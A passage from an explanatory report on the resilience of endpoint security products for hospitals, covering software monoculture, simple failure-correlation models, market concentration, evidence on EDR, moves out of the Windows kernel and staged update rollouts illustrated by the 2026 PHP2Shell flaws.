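The first doubt is weaker for defensive products with a fast update channel, because the channel removes some of the differences between computers that protected them from Storm. In July 2024, even customers who had chosen to stay on an older version of CrowdStrike's sensor received the faulty file.

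Birman and Schneider (2009) went further in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, arguing that a monoculture can be a sensible defence if it comes with automated diversity. (Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is not the Schneier of the 2003 report.) The idea came out of an October 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider (2008) reports the participants' conclusions in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*.

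The participants thought a monoculture would help against configuration attacks, which exploit unsafe settings. Experts can work out one safe configuration and use it everywhere, whereas in a very mixed network somebody will almost certainly configure a machine wrongly. A monoculture makes technology attacks worse, because these exploit programming errors and every computer has the same ones. The participants thought diversity could increase the danger from trust attacks, which exploit trusted connections between machines, since a mixed network is more likely to contain one weak machine that lets an intruder into the rest.

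The workshop recommended adopting the monoculture and then varying each copy automatically. Windows Vista already did some of this by placing parts of the operating system at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attack written for one computer would usually fail on another.

This advice was based on the belief that configuration errors were the main weakness at the time, which the participants had no data to confirm. Automated diversity also has a serious drawback for hospitals. When it defeats an attack, the program usually crashes, so the intruder gains nothing but the user loses the program too. It would not have helped in the CrowdStrike outage either, because no attacker was involved. Defensive products can also undo the protection that diversity provides, as Sophos's antivirus software did.

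### One product in 100 hospitals

Suppose a region has n = 100 hospitals, and each has a p = 1% chance in any year that its security product will stop its computers. Let r be the correlation between failures at any two hospitals. If r is 0, one hospital's failure makes another's no more or less likely, and if r is 1, they always fail together.

The expected number of failures in a year is np, which is 1 whatever the correlation. The variance, a measure of how widely the number swings around that average, is:

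np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)

Each hospital contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of hospitals adds rp(1 − p). When the correlation r is 0, the pairs add nothing and the variance is 0.99. The variance rises to about 10.8 when r is 0.1, and to 99 when r is 1. When r is 1, all the hospitals fail together in one year out of 100, on average, and none fails in the other 99.

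Even a very small correlation matters when the number of organisations is large. If 10,000 hospitals each had the same 1% chance of failing in a year, an average of 100 would fail each year. If they failed independently, the number would typically vary by about 10 in either direction. A correlation of 0.01 would raise that variation to about 100, although someone comparing two hospitals probably wouldn't notice the correlation.

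A hospital that fails alone can send its ambulances to a nearby hospital, but not if they all fail on the same day, so 100 failures at once probably do more than 100 times the harm of one. Each hospital's own chance of failing is still 1%, whether or not it shares a product with the others. Its manager therefore has little reason to pay extra for a product the neighbours don't use, since this would mostly benefit other hospitals' patients. Geer and colleagues made a similar point when they called for governments to intervene.

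### Two products instead of one

Suppose 50 hospitals use one product and 50 use another. Each product has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the two fail independently, and a failure stops every hospital that uses the product. The table compares this split with all 100 hospitals sharing one product, and with installing both products on every computer.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least 50 hospitals fail | Chance that all 100 fail |
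|---|---|---|
| One product everywhere | 1% | 1% |
| Two products, 50 hospitals each | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both products on every computer | 1.99% | 1.99% |

The average is still one failure a year in the second arrangement, and the variance falls by half, to 49.5. Whether the region is safer depends on how many hospitals it needs. If it can cope with 50, it is in trouble only when both products fail, so its risk falls from 1% to 0.01%. If it needs 51, losing either product is too much, and its risk nearly doubles. (The true chance of losing everything would be lower than 0.01%, because this calculation treats two failures in the same year as simultaneous, and most outages last hours or days.)

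The 50% limit in the 2003 report would therefore protect only services that can run at half capacity. A region that needs 60 working hospitals would have to divide its hospitals among at least three products of roughly equal size, so that losing one left about 67 working. Its risk would then be about 0.03%. Schneier's remark that two products are little better than one is too pessimistic for the first region and too optimistic for the second.

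Installing both products on every computer is the worst arrangement for this kind of failure, because either product can stop the machine, though running both may catch more attacks. Dekker worries that organisations add defences far more readily than they remove them, because nobody can disprove the claim that removing one would make the organisation less secure. The cybersecurity framework of the US standards agency NIST has grown from about 400 recommended controls to 1,200, and Dekker considers the benefit of many overlapping measures uncertain.

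Dividing the hospitals between two products is also less effective against a deliberate attack than against an accident. An attacker can prepare for both products. Geer and colleagues noted that the Nimda worm could get into a computer through any of five flaws. A spy who wants one particular patient's records needs only a flaw in the product that patient's hospital uses, whatever the other 99 have installed.

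### Do different programs fail independently?

The 0.01% figure is correct only if the two products fail independently. If their failures had a correlation of 0.1, the chance of losing all 100 hospitals would be about 0.11%, which is about eleven times as high but still much lower than with a single product.

Engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions together and accepting the majority's answer. This works best if the versions fail independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each of the 27 resulting programs had to pass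 200 test cases before running on a million more.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 test cases. If they had failed independently, about 127 such cases would have been expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two test cases, eight programs failed at once.

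The shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, a program can measure the angle they form. More than one student remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, so a shared teacher does not explain them.

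Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of inaccuracy. The original paper acknowledges that it covers only one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. It concludes that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but not that it is useless.

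A recent repetition of Knight and Leveson's experiment supports both halves of that conclusion. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents and tested 48 of the resulting programs on a million cases. Two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had not blamed for the errors in their own experiment. Having three programs vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

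Competing security products differ more than these programs did, since their makers do not work from one specification. But they have to solve the same hard problems, and Symantec's engine and ClamAV both had flaws in the code that unpacks ASPack files. Two brands may also contain the same engine; Sophos, for example, licensed its engine to other companies. Security products on one computer usually act separately rather than by vote, so a wrong verdict from any product with permission to block a file is enough to block it.

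The evidence from operating systems is more encouraging. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018) describes a study of 2,270 flaws found in 11 operating systems over 18 years, which found that a service could gain a lot of security by running copies on several of them. The study counted known flaws rather than failures on the same day, and it did not cover faulty updates.

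### How concentrated is the market?

CrowdStrike and Microsoft together hold an estimated 40% of the $18 billion market for endpoint protection (antivirus, EDR and similar products), according to IT Channel Oxygen's account of a 2026 report by the research firm Gartner. IDC's *Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025) describes the market as fragmented, with no single dominant vendor. These descriptions can both be right, because two companies with a combined 40% are far less dominant than Windows was in 2003.

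But the leaders have been growing. IDC's *Endpoint Security Market Shares 2022* put CrowdStrike at 17.7% and Microsoft at 16.4% in the year to June 2022, up from 13.8% and 13.1% a year earlier. Microsoft, quoting IDC, gives its own share as 25.8% in 2023 and 28.6% in 2024. IDC and Gartner probably define the market differently, so it is safer to follow one firm's figures over time than to combine them. Subtracting Microsoft's 28.6% from Gartner's 40%, for example, would leave CrowdStrike with only about 11%, well below its share in 2022.

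IDC's older figures measure revenue, which is not the same as the number of computers, still less their importance. An expensive product on a few servers can count for as much as a cheap one on thousands of laptops. The CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1% of Windows computers, but Dekker writes that it disrupted about 60% of the Fortune 500. (That may really be the share of those companies that were CrowdStrike customers.)

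A worldwide share also hides concentration in one place or industry. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman borrow a measure from ecology that helps show this, the effective number of species. It is the number of equally common species that would be as diverse as the actual mixture. For shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

A market split evenly between two products scores 2, and one split 75% to 25% scores about 1.75. Desktop operating systems scored just under 1.4 in June 2013, when Windows had 91.5% of the market.

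A world market in which two vendors have 20% each and twelve others have 5% each would score about 11.5, which sounds healthy. But if nine in ten hospitals in one region had chosen the same vendor, that region would score about 1.4, no better than desktop operating systems in 2013. An official worried about emergency care needs the regional score, which can't be calculated from the published market shares. IDC reports that shares vary with customer size, so the worldwide average is probably a poor guide to any particular sector.

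The score also depends on what counts as a separate species. When Hernandez-Castro and Rossman counted each version of Windows, macOS and other desktop systems separately, the desktop score rose from 1.4 to nearly 4, although versions of the same system share millions of lines of code. Counting security products by brand would also overstate diversity if several brands used the same engine.

### What customers gain from pooled data

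An attack on one customer of a large vendor can help protect the others. Suppose criminals try a new technique on one organisation after another, and a vendor can write a rule to stop it as soon as one customer has been hit. If every organisation uses that vendor, there is one victim, but if ten vendors split the market and share no information, there could be ten. Dekker gives this shared protection as the good reason for CrowdStrike's frequent updates, which spread threat information among its customers.

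The example overstates the large vendor's advantage because it assumes that the first victim notices the attack. A spy who chooses targets carefully may go unnoticed for months, as happened with SolarWinds. The example also assumes that every customer gets the new rule immediately, and that kind of immediate delivery made the faulty file of July 2024 so damaging.

Organisations that use different software can still share the same information, because vendors can exchange descriptions of new attacks and each write their own rules. This keeps much of the benefit of a shared defence while limiting the damage from a bug in any one vendor's code. Some errors could still spread between vendors. If one vendor wrongly reported a harmless Windows file as malicious and the others copied the verdict without checking, their customers could all lose the file.

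### Does EDR prevent break-ins?

The case for accepting these risks is that endpoint tools stop attacks. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies that compared the defences of real organisations with what later happened to them. Eleven of the studies came from industry. The strongest results were for reducing the number of systems and services that attackers can reach, followed by installing patches quickly. Organisations with endpoint detection also had fewer incidents, but the difference was moderate and few studies had examined it, partly because researchers can't tell from an outside scan whether a company uses endpoint detection.

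The most specific figures come from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), which matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with American insurance claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each defence, the study divided the chance of an incident among companies without the defence by the chance among companies with it. The ratio for advanced endpoint security was 2.23. Taken at face value, this means companies with such a tool were about 55% less likely to report an incident.

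The ratio for endpoint tools is hard to take at face value because Marsh McLennan tested each defence alone, and a company that buys these tools probably takes more care in other ways too. Some of the other ratios are also hard to believe as measures of cause and effect. The largest, 5.58, was for software that automatically enforces safe settings, but 96% of companies had this, so the ratio compares nearly everyone with an unusual 4%. Requiring a second proof of identity for administrators scored 0.85, meaning that companies with this precaution reported more incidents than those without it, though the precaution is unlikely to have caused the extra incidents.

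Woods and Seymour give another example of the same problem. Among companies that were attacked, 69% of those that required a second proof of identity at login paid a ransom, compared with 81% of those that didn't. A login check can't restore encrypted files, so the more plausible explanation is that better-run companies have both login checks and working recovery plans. A randomised trial would deal with this problem, but none of the 18 studies was one. Companies that sell security or insurance also have some choice about which results to publish.

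Later figures compare companies by the share of their computers that run EDR, which is a better test than whether they own it. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each 25-point rise in the share of workstations and laptops covered went with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. Four such steps, from no coverage to full coverage, compound to a reduction of about a third. That is less than the earlier 55%, and even a third may overstate EDR's effect, because careful companies probably still cover more of their machines. But the pattern is what one would expect if EDR works, and there is a clear way it could.

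The cause of the outage is better established than the benefit of EDR. Nobody disputes that CrowdStrike's file crashed the computers, whereas the insurance claims are real events but their link to EDR is uncertain. The financial evidence is no better for the outage than for the benefit, because the best-known estimate of the losses comes from a model and the Marsh ratios don't give the value of the attacks prevented.

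For a single hospital, the evidence still favours having EDR, because a moderate reduction in break-ins every year is probably worth a rare outage that most hospitals recover from within days. But the evidence doesn't show that every hospital should have the same EDR. The studies compare companies with and without a type of tool, and Woods and Seymour found almost nothing that compares one endpoint product with another. A region could therefore divide its hospitals among several good products without giving up any benefit that these studies have measured, though it would have to pay for the extra expertise.

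The claims studies also provide little evidence about rare failures that hit everyone at once. The 2023 figures cover one year, which had no endpoint outage on the scale of July 2024, so they could reflect the break-ins that endpoint tools prevented but not the damage such an outage does. The 2025 figures count breach claims, which would exclude an outage with no intruder. Insurers could measure both the prevented break-ins and the outage damage by matching all their 2024 claims, including those for the CrowdStrike outage, with the products their customers used at the time.

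## Can these tools do their job with less power?

Security tools can do most of their work outside the kernel, as they already do on Macs. Microsoft is slowly moving Windows in the same direction. It released an interface for this in November 2026, but the first products to use it will keep some kernel code. A tool outside the kernel is much less likely to crash the whole computer. It can still delete the wrong file, cut a ward off from the network or expose its passwords to an intruder, because none of these requires kernel access.

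### Apple's Endpoint Security

In 2019 Apple introduced an interface called Endpoint Security and began closing the Mac's kernel to other companies' code. When someone opens a program, the kernel pauses the launch and queries the security tool, which runs in user mode. The tool replies with "allow" or "deny", and the kernel enforces the reply. Opening, renaming and deleting files work the same way. For many other events the tool receives only a notice, so it can record them but not prevent them. A separate interface, also in user mode, covers network traffic.

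Every query has a deadline, because a tool that never replied would freeze the program waiting for it. If the tool misses the deadline, macOS shuts it down. After a shutdown or a crash, activity continues without the tool until it restarts. This design fails open, so a bad content file could leave thousands of Macs poorly protected but still usable.

The vendors also depend on Apple, which decides who may use the interface and what it reports. In October 2022, a bug in the new macOS Ventura cut many security tools off from the files they were supposed to scan. The Macs otherwise worked normally, so their owners could easily have missed the problem. Vendors could suggest a workaround but had to wait for Apple to fix the bug.

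### eBPF on Linux

Linux takes a different approach, called eBPF, which lets security tools run small programs inside the kernel if those programs first pass an inspection. Before the kernel runs an eBPF program, a component called the verifier works through the paths the program could take, tracking the range of values each variable could hold. It rejects the program unless every memory access stays within bounds and the program is certain to finish.

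In 2024, CrowdStrike's Windows driver read past the end of a list. An eBPF program that could do the same would not load until its programmer added the missing check.

An eBPF program can observe files, processes and network traffic across the whole machine. Since 2020, on Linux systems with the right settings, it has also been able to block an action before it happens. On other systems it can send a signal that kills the offending process, but the process may have done some damage by then. The verifier's limits make eBPF unsuitable for unpacking archives or running a large machine-learning model, so a security product does that work in an ordinary user-mode program. If that program crashes, its eBPF programs either keep enforcing their rules or disappear with it, depending on how the vendor set them up.

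The verifier is itself a large, complicated piece of kernel code. Researchers have repeatedly found errors in it that let a malicious program take over the kernel, and many versions of Linux now stop ordinary users from loading eBPF programs. In 2024, weeks before the Windows outage, Red Hat documented that CrowdStrike's sensor had triggered crashes on its version of Linux while using eBPF. The fault was in the kernel, and the temporary remedy was to switch the sensor back to its older kernel module. So eBPF makes a crash much less likely, but it relies on one verifier shared by all eBPF programs.

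### Sandboxes and memory-safe code

Neither of these designs makes it safer to open a hostile file. To reduce that risk, Microsoft added a sandbox to Defender in October 2018, initially as an optional setting. It split the antivirus program into two processes. One keeps high privileges, collects files and removes malware. It passes each file's contents to the other, which has very few rights and does the dangerous work of unpacking the contents and checking them for malware.

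Defender can see and block as much with the sandbox as without it. If a damaged file crashes the restricted process, the privileged one can start another. An attacker who takes over the restricted process still needs a second flaw to escape it. The flaw that Project Zero found in 2017, by contrast, gave SYSTEM rights immediately. But even without escaping, the attacker would control the scanner's verdicts and could pass every file as harmless.

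The sandbox also leaves the privileged process exposed to other kinds of mistake. For example, restricting the code that parses files would probably have made no difference to the Defender link flaw of May 2026.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust deal with the parsing errors more directly, because they check every access to a list. They would have prevented many of the flaws that Xue and Project Zero found. Rewriting old parsers is slow, though. ClamAV has used Rust for some components since 2022, but in 2026 its maintainers were still fixing errors from 2004 in the older code.

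A Rust program usually stops when it runs into a problem its programmers did not plan for, as Cloudflare's newer proxy did in November 2025. The same failure in a kernel driver could halt the computer. Rust prevents a program from reading or overwriting the wrong memory, which matters most against attackers, but programmers still have to decide what the program should do when something else goes wrong.

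### Microsoft's endpoint security platform

Microsoft announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative in November 2024, four months after the CrowdStrike outage. It includes rules for releasing updates gradually and ways to repair computers that will not start. It also addresses kernel access through the Windows endpoint security platform, which Microsoft opened to selected vendors as a private preview in July 2025. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), the platform would allow security products to run in user mode "just as apps do".

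Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET told the trade publication Channel Dive that the work was "a huge, huge task". Microsoft asked vendors to list every feature they needed to keep, which meant going back through decades of code. Each vendor's code worked differently. About a dozen companies worked closely with Microsoft under non-disclosure agreements and built their products while the interface was still changing.

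Outside experts doubted that the result could match a kernel driver. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in how Windows works, warned that a short-lived malicious process might finish before a user-mode program could react. Speed was another worry, because if starting a large application triggers 10,000 checks and each adds a tenth of a millisecond, the user waits an extra second. Anscombe feared that customers would turn off protections if their computers slowed down.

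The finished platform addresses much of this by keeping enforcement in the kernel, as *The Windows Endpoint Security Platform From the Outside* (Adrian, 2026) explains. Traditionally, a vendor's driver intercepts an action and requests a verdict from the vendor's user-mode service, while the program that triggered the check waits. On the new platform, a product can turn its rules into decision graphs, which are branching sequences of tests, and pass them to a Microsoft driver that applies them in the kernel before the action goes ahead. The driver also notifies the product of events without making the programs involved wait.

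This works for rules that a vendor can write in advance. A judgement that involves unpacking a file or running a machine-learning model still has to be made elsewhere, with the delay that Yosifovich and Anscombe described.

It also means that the vendor's code moves out of the kernel while its rules stay there. The component that failed in July 2024 was also a kernel driver reading frequently changed rules from a security company. Microsoft's version should be safer, partly because its driver is written in Rust. Microsoft's *What's next* adds that Windows has mechanisms to restore the system if a product or rule causes trouble during startup, whereas CrowdStrike's customers needed someone to delete a file by hand.

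But Microsoft's driver is a new component that competing products share. A hospital group that split its wards between Sophos and CrowdStrike to avoid a common failure would still have the same Microsoft driver under both. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about common mechanisms applies here, although the computers already shared the rest of Windows.

### How far the move had got by December 2026

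Microsoft made the platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Sophos planned to release the first version of Sophos Endpoint for it by the end of the year, and Bitdefender planned to start with its free antivirus. ESET's business product is due in February 2027 and CrowdStrike's Falcon by the end of March. Products from SentinelOne, Trellix and Trend Micro's TrendAI should follow by the middle of the year. So in early December 2026, the platform protected few hospital computers, if any.

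The vendors will still run some code in the kernel after these changes. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes all eight products on Microsoft's list as making a partial transition. CrowdStrike's technology chief, Alex Ionescu, says the platform will "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already has. The component that crashed in 2024 may therefore stay in the kernel for some time. Moving the interpreter out of that driver would help CrowdStrike's customers more than adding a second way to collect data.

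The gaps in the platform give vendors a reason to keep their drivers. The first release covers files, processes, the registry and the Object Manager, the part of Windows that tracks the things programs can open, but Microsoft does not list network traffic. A user-mode program can already tell Windows to block certain connections, but *Windows Filtering Platform (WFP)*, a technical guide, explains that inspecting the contents of traffic is done by kernel drivers. In 2021, Romain Dumont of the security firm Quarkslab found that Defender was doing its own network inspection in the kernel.

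Leaving network inspection there is risky because anyone who can send the computer a packet can reach the code. The Witty worm exploited network inspection code in 2004. In June 2026, the security blog MalwareTech described a remotely exploitable flaw in the kernel driver of Comodo's firewall.

Another obstacle is that older versions of Windows lack the new platform. A vendor that still supports those versions, as CrowdStrike does, has to maintain its driver and decide whether to keep using it on new computers too.

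### Did the European Union keep the kernel open?

Days after the outage, a Microsoft spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company could not close Windows as Apple had closed macOS, because of an understanding with the European Commission. In December 2009, while settling competition disputes with the Commission, Microsoft had promised to document the Windows interfaces that its own security products used and to make them available to competing products.

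That wording requires equal access and does not mention the kernel. As long as Defender relied on the kernel, Microsoft could not have shut its rivals out of it without breaking the undertaking. But it could have moved Defender to a user-mode interface and offered everyone else the same one. Even if the undertaking applied in full in 2024, it explains why Microsoft could not immediately copy Apple and keep Defender as it was, but not why Microsoft had built no adequate alternative in 15 years.

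The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to choose its business model and to adapt its security to new threats, as long as it followed competition law. It added that Microsoft had not raised the security problem with it before or after the outage. The second point weakens Microsoft's case, because a company that thought a legal promise was endangering its customers would probably ask for a change.

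In 2006 Microsoft's rivals Symantec and McAfee complained when it stopped other companies' software from altering the kernel in 64-bit versions of Windows Vista, and Microsoft agreed to provide new interfaces for them. After the 2024 outage Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, warned regulators against letting Microsoft become the only company able to offer effective endpoint security. ESET insisted that security products must keep the option of kernel access.

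Their concern is reasonable, because Microsoft would design the interface and decide which events it reported, while selling a product that competed with every vendor using it. Apple has less of a conflict, since it builds basic malware protection into macOS but does not sell a rival to Falcon. Microsoft is also not entirely neutral about its rivals. In CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, a company representative claims to be "very agnostic" about which products customers choose, but by April 2026 Microsoft was saying that most Windows 11 users did not need another company's antivirus, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft* (2026).

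So far, though, the platform does not look like a way of shutting rivals out. Cimpanu writes that Microsoft involved the major vendors in the design to avoid accusations of favouring Defender, and Sophos praised its "thoughtful approach to equity" in 2025. Defender itself will adopt the platform after Sophos and Bitdefender, and only in a preview version, in early 2027. Fairness will be harder to maintain if Microsoft ever requires its rivals to leave the kernel, because Defender would then have to give up its own drivers as well. One of those drivers removes malware while Windows starts. SC Media's *Researchers find way to weaponize Windows Defender's own driver* (2026) reports that anyone with administrator rights who knows how to load it can use it to delete files from inside the kernel.

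### Is a tool outside the kernel easier to disable?

Current versions of Windows can run security software in user mode as a protected process, which even an administrator's programs cannot normally alter. Jeff Tang, a Windows security consultant, told Channel Dive that a security tool in user mode is on the same level as malware, so each has the same opportunity to stop the other, but this is too strong for versions with that protection. Researchers have found ways around it, though, and Microsoft has had to strengthen it.

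The protection does little against an intruder who gets into the kernel, for example by installing another company's driver with a known flaw. Criminals already use such methods to shut down EDR products. Taking security tools out of the kernel could therefore make matters worse if Windows kept allowing thousands of other drivers in. Apple largely avoided this problem by closing the kernel to almost everyone. Microsoft is tightening its driver standards alongside the new platform, and the stricter standards may matter as much for security as the platform does.

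### Which of the earlier failures would these designs have changed?

The table assumes that a vendor had fully adopted each design before the failure, which no Windows vendor has yet done with Microsoft's platform.

| Failure | User-mode tool | eBPF | Sandboxed scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Milder | Prevented, unless the verifier failed | Milder, if the sandbox held the rule interpreter |
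| McAfee, 2010 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Symantec engine flaws, 2016 | Milder | Milder | Much milder |
| Defender link flaw, 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Probably unchanged |
| Orion, 2020, and Stryker, 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

If CrowdStrike's interpreter had run in user mode, the sensor would have crashed but customers' computers would have kept running, and a separate updater could have fetched the corrected file without anyone visiting the machines. The hospitals would have had weak protection for an hour or two. Either of the first two designs would have required moving Symantec's file-unpacking code out of the kernel, but an attacker could still have taken over the program it ran in. A sandbox would have limited what that program could do.

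McAfee's customers needed a limit on what the scanner could delete, wherever it ran. Current Macs have such a limit because macOS keeps its own files on a sealed part of the disk that even a program with full administrator rights cannot change while the computer is running. A security tool can still delete a hospital's records or charting program by mistake, but not the operating system.

The attackers who used Orion and Intune relied on stored accounts and a wipe command, not on kernel code. Reducing that kind of power means giving each account fewer rights and limiting how many devices each command can affect, whether or not the software runs in the kernel.

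## Can a bad update or command be stopped before it reaches every machine?

A vendor can usually stop a bad update early if the damage is quick and visible. In a staged rollout, the vendor sends the update to a small group of machines first and continues only if they keep working. CrowdStrike's file of July 2024 would have failed such a test within minutes. Staged rollout is much weaker against malicious code that waits before acting, and it does not apply to a command that an intruder sends from a customer's own console. It also delays the update for most machines, which is riskier now that attackers need less time than they used to.

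### From a test group to everyone

The procedure that CrowdStrike adopted after the outage is typical. The company first sends new detection rules to test machines, known as canaries. If the canaries keep working, it sends the rules to the first of several groups of customers' computers, called rings. It then waits and collects reports from the sensors. Crashes and slow performance are signs of trouble. So is a sudden jump in detections, because it may mean that a new rule matches harmless files, as McAfee's did in 2010. The company withdraws the rules if it sees a problem. Otherwise, it sends them to a larger ring and waits again.

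A crashed computer can't report the crash, so the vendor also has to count the machines that have stopped checking in. If a tenth of the first ring stopped checking in just after an update, and the number normally varies by about 1% a week, the cause would be fairly clear.

Suppose a vendor's customers have 8.5 million computers, the number that crashed in July 2024, and the first ring holds 1% of them. A fault that appears immediately would crash 85,000 computers, and the other 8,415,000 would never receive the file. Repairs at half an hour per computer, the estimate for McAfee's customers, would take 42,500 hours instead of 4.25 million.

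A smaller first ring would expose fewer people to a bad update but miss more faults. If a fault affects one computer in 10,000, a ring of 85,000 would have eight or nine crashes, which might not stand out from the ordinary ones. A ring of 850 would probably have none. Missing such a fault is often tolerable, since it would crash only about 850 computers in all. But those 850 might be every unit of one hospital workstation model, so the first ring needs to include the kinds of machine that matter most, even though their owners have the most reason to want updates last.

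### When is it worth waiting?

Let p be the probability that an update is bad in a way the first ring would reveal, L the loss avoided by catching it there, and A the expected loss from attacks that the update would have prevented during the wait. Staging pays when:

p × L > A

Suppose one update in 10,000 would cause an outage like CrowdStrike's, which at one update a day means an outage about every 27 years. If the loss from an outage (L) is $5.4 billion, the modelled loss to the Fortune 500 in 2024, the expected loss (p × L) is $540,000 per update. If a break-in costs a customer $5 million on average, staging saves money overall as long as the wait allows fewer than about one extra break-in for every nine updates. That seems likely for a routine update and a wait of an hour or so.

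Now suppose that attackers are already trying to exploit the flaw that the update fixes, and each day without it carries a 1% chance of a wave of attacks costing $1 billion. A day's wait costs $10 million on average, far more than it gains. An hour's wait costs about $417,000, still less than the $540,000 it gains.

These numbers are invented, except for the $5.4 billion. But a crash usually shows within minutes, so most of the benefit of waiting comes early, while the danger from attackers keeps growing. That favours keeping a short first stage even in an emergency, then expanding the rollout much faster than usual. The first stage is also more valuable in an emergency, when skipping it is most tempting, because a rushed fix is more likely to be faulty.

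### PHP2Shell and the price of waiting

About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. Some firewalls contain PHP, though it is not itself a defensive tool. Everyone who used it had to choose whether to test the fixes first or install them immediately.

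The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that PHP's developers saw the first signs of the main flaw in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it then, and the security team could not agree on a repair because every option would break existing software or cause another problem. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying fault, and Calif had a working attack. Its researchers had used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, an engineer who audited the same code in 2024 writes that three teams produced working attacks within six weeks, although the code had not changed.

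PHP's maintainers also staged their release, aiming to get the fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). Staged releases usually start with the least important machines, but the maintainers put the largest hosts first because they had the most to lose from an attack. The flaws stayed largely secret until 20 October, when their reference numbers began to circulate online. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and PHP released the fixes early.

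*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes were released, and that large-scale attempts began soon after the release. Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said that none had worked, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), experts said that most public attack code worked only in laboratory conditions.

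Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) describes a more capable attacker, who broke into 24 firewalls by combining PHP2Shell with another flaw. The security company Dream, which investigated the break-ins, found that the attacker had started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed it to 240. Dream also found traces of the AI tools Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi, which suggests that AI helped but doesn't show how much time it saved. Most of the break-ins took place on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the fix. A company that tried each patch on a few machines for a week, once a sensible habit, would have left its other machines vulnerable on those days.

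Other attackers have been quicker still. WordPress, the software behind many websites, fixed a serious flaw on 17 July 2026, and attackers were exploiting the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). The flaw was so severe that WordPress had turned on forced automatic updates, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). In April, cPanel, which makes software for managing web servers, published an emergency fix to all its release tiers at once, including the long-term tier meant for cautious customers.

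Hurrying can also cause problems. The PHP repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines, but it was incomplete. PHP had to finish it on 19 November, when it also fixed other critical flaws, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Banks in Japan went offline during the October emergency, apparently as a precaution, since officials there knew of no successful attack. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. Whittaker thinks the industry was lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

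Another PHP flaw became public two days after the October release, but PHP's maintainers planned no emergency patch for it (Fadilpašić, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, 2026). They scheduled the fix for 19 November, nearly four weeks after the disclosure (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026).

An hour's trial on a few servers would have been acceptable in October, and probably even in July. For many organisations, the trial would have been the shortest part of the delay. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to confirm that it had installed.

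### What a healthy first group can hide

SUNBURST stayed inactive for two weeks, so it would have outlasted a short trial. A longer trial alone would not have helped much, because the backdoor did not crash servers or slow them noticeably, and the usual health signals would still have looked normal on day 20. Somebody would have had to check the first machines to receive the update for suspicious behaviour, such as contact with an unfamiliar internet address. A company that held back every update for three weeks would also have been an easy target in October 2026.

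Some accidental faults also get past a staged rollout. A fault triggered by a particular date may appear on every machine that day, long after the rollout has finished. Other faults appear only at scale. A new version that contacts the vendor's servers too often may cause no trouble with 85,000 computers but overwhelm the servers with 8.5 million.

Many companies also have a faster route that skips staged rollout, and Cloudflare caused its December 2025 outage by using one. Management consoles bypass the stages too, because a command such as the wipe at Stryker is not an update.

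### Limits on mass commands

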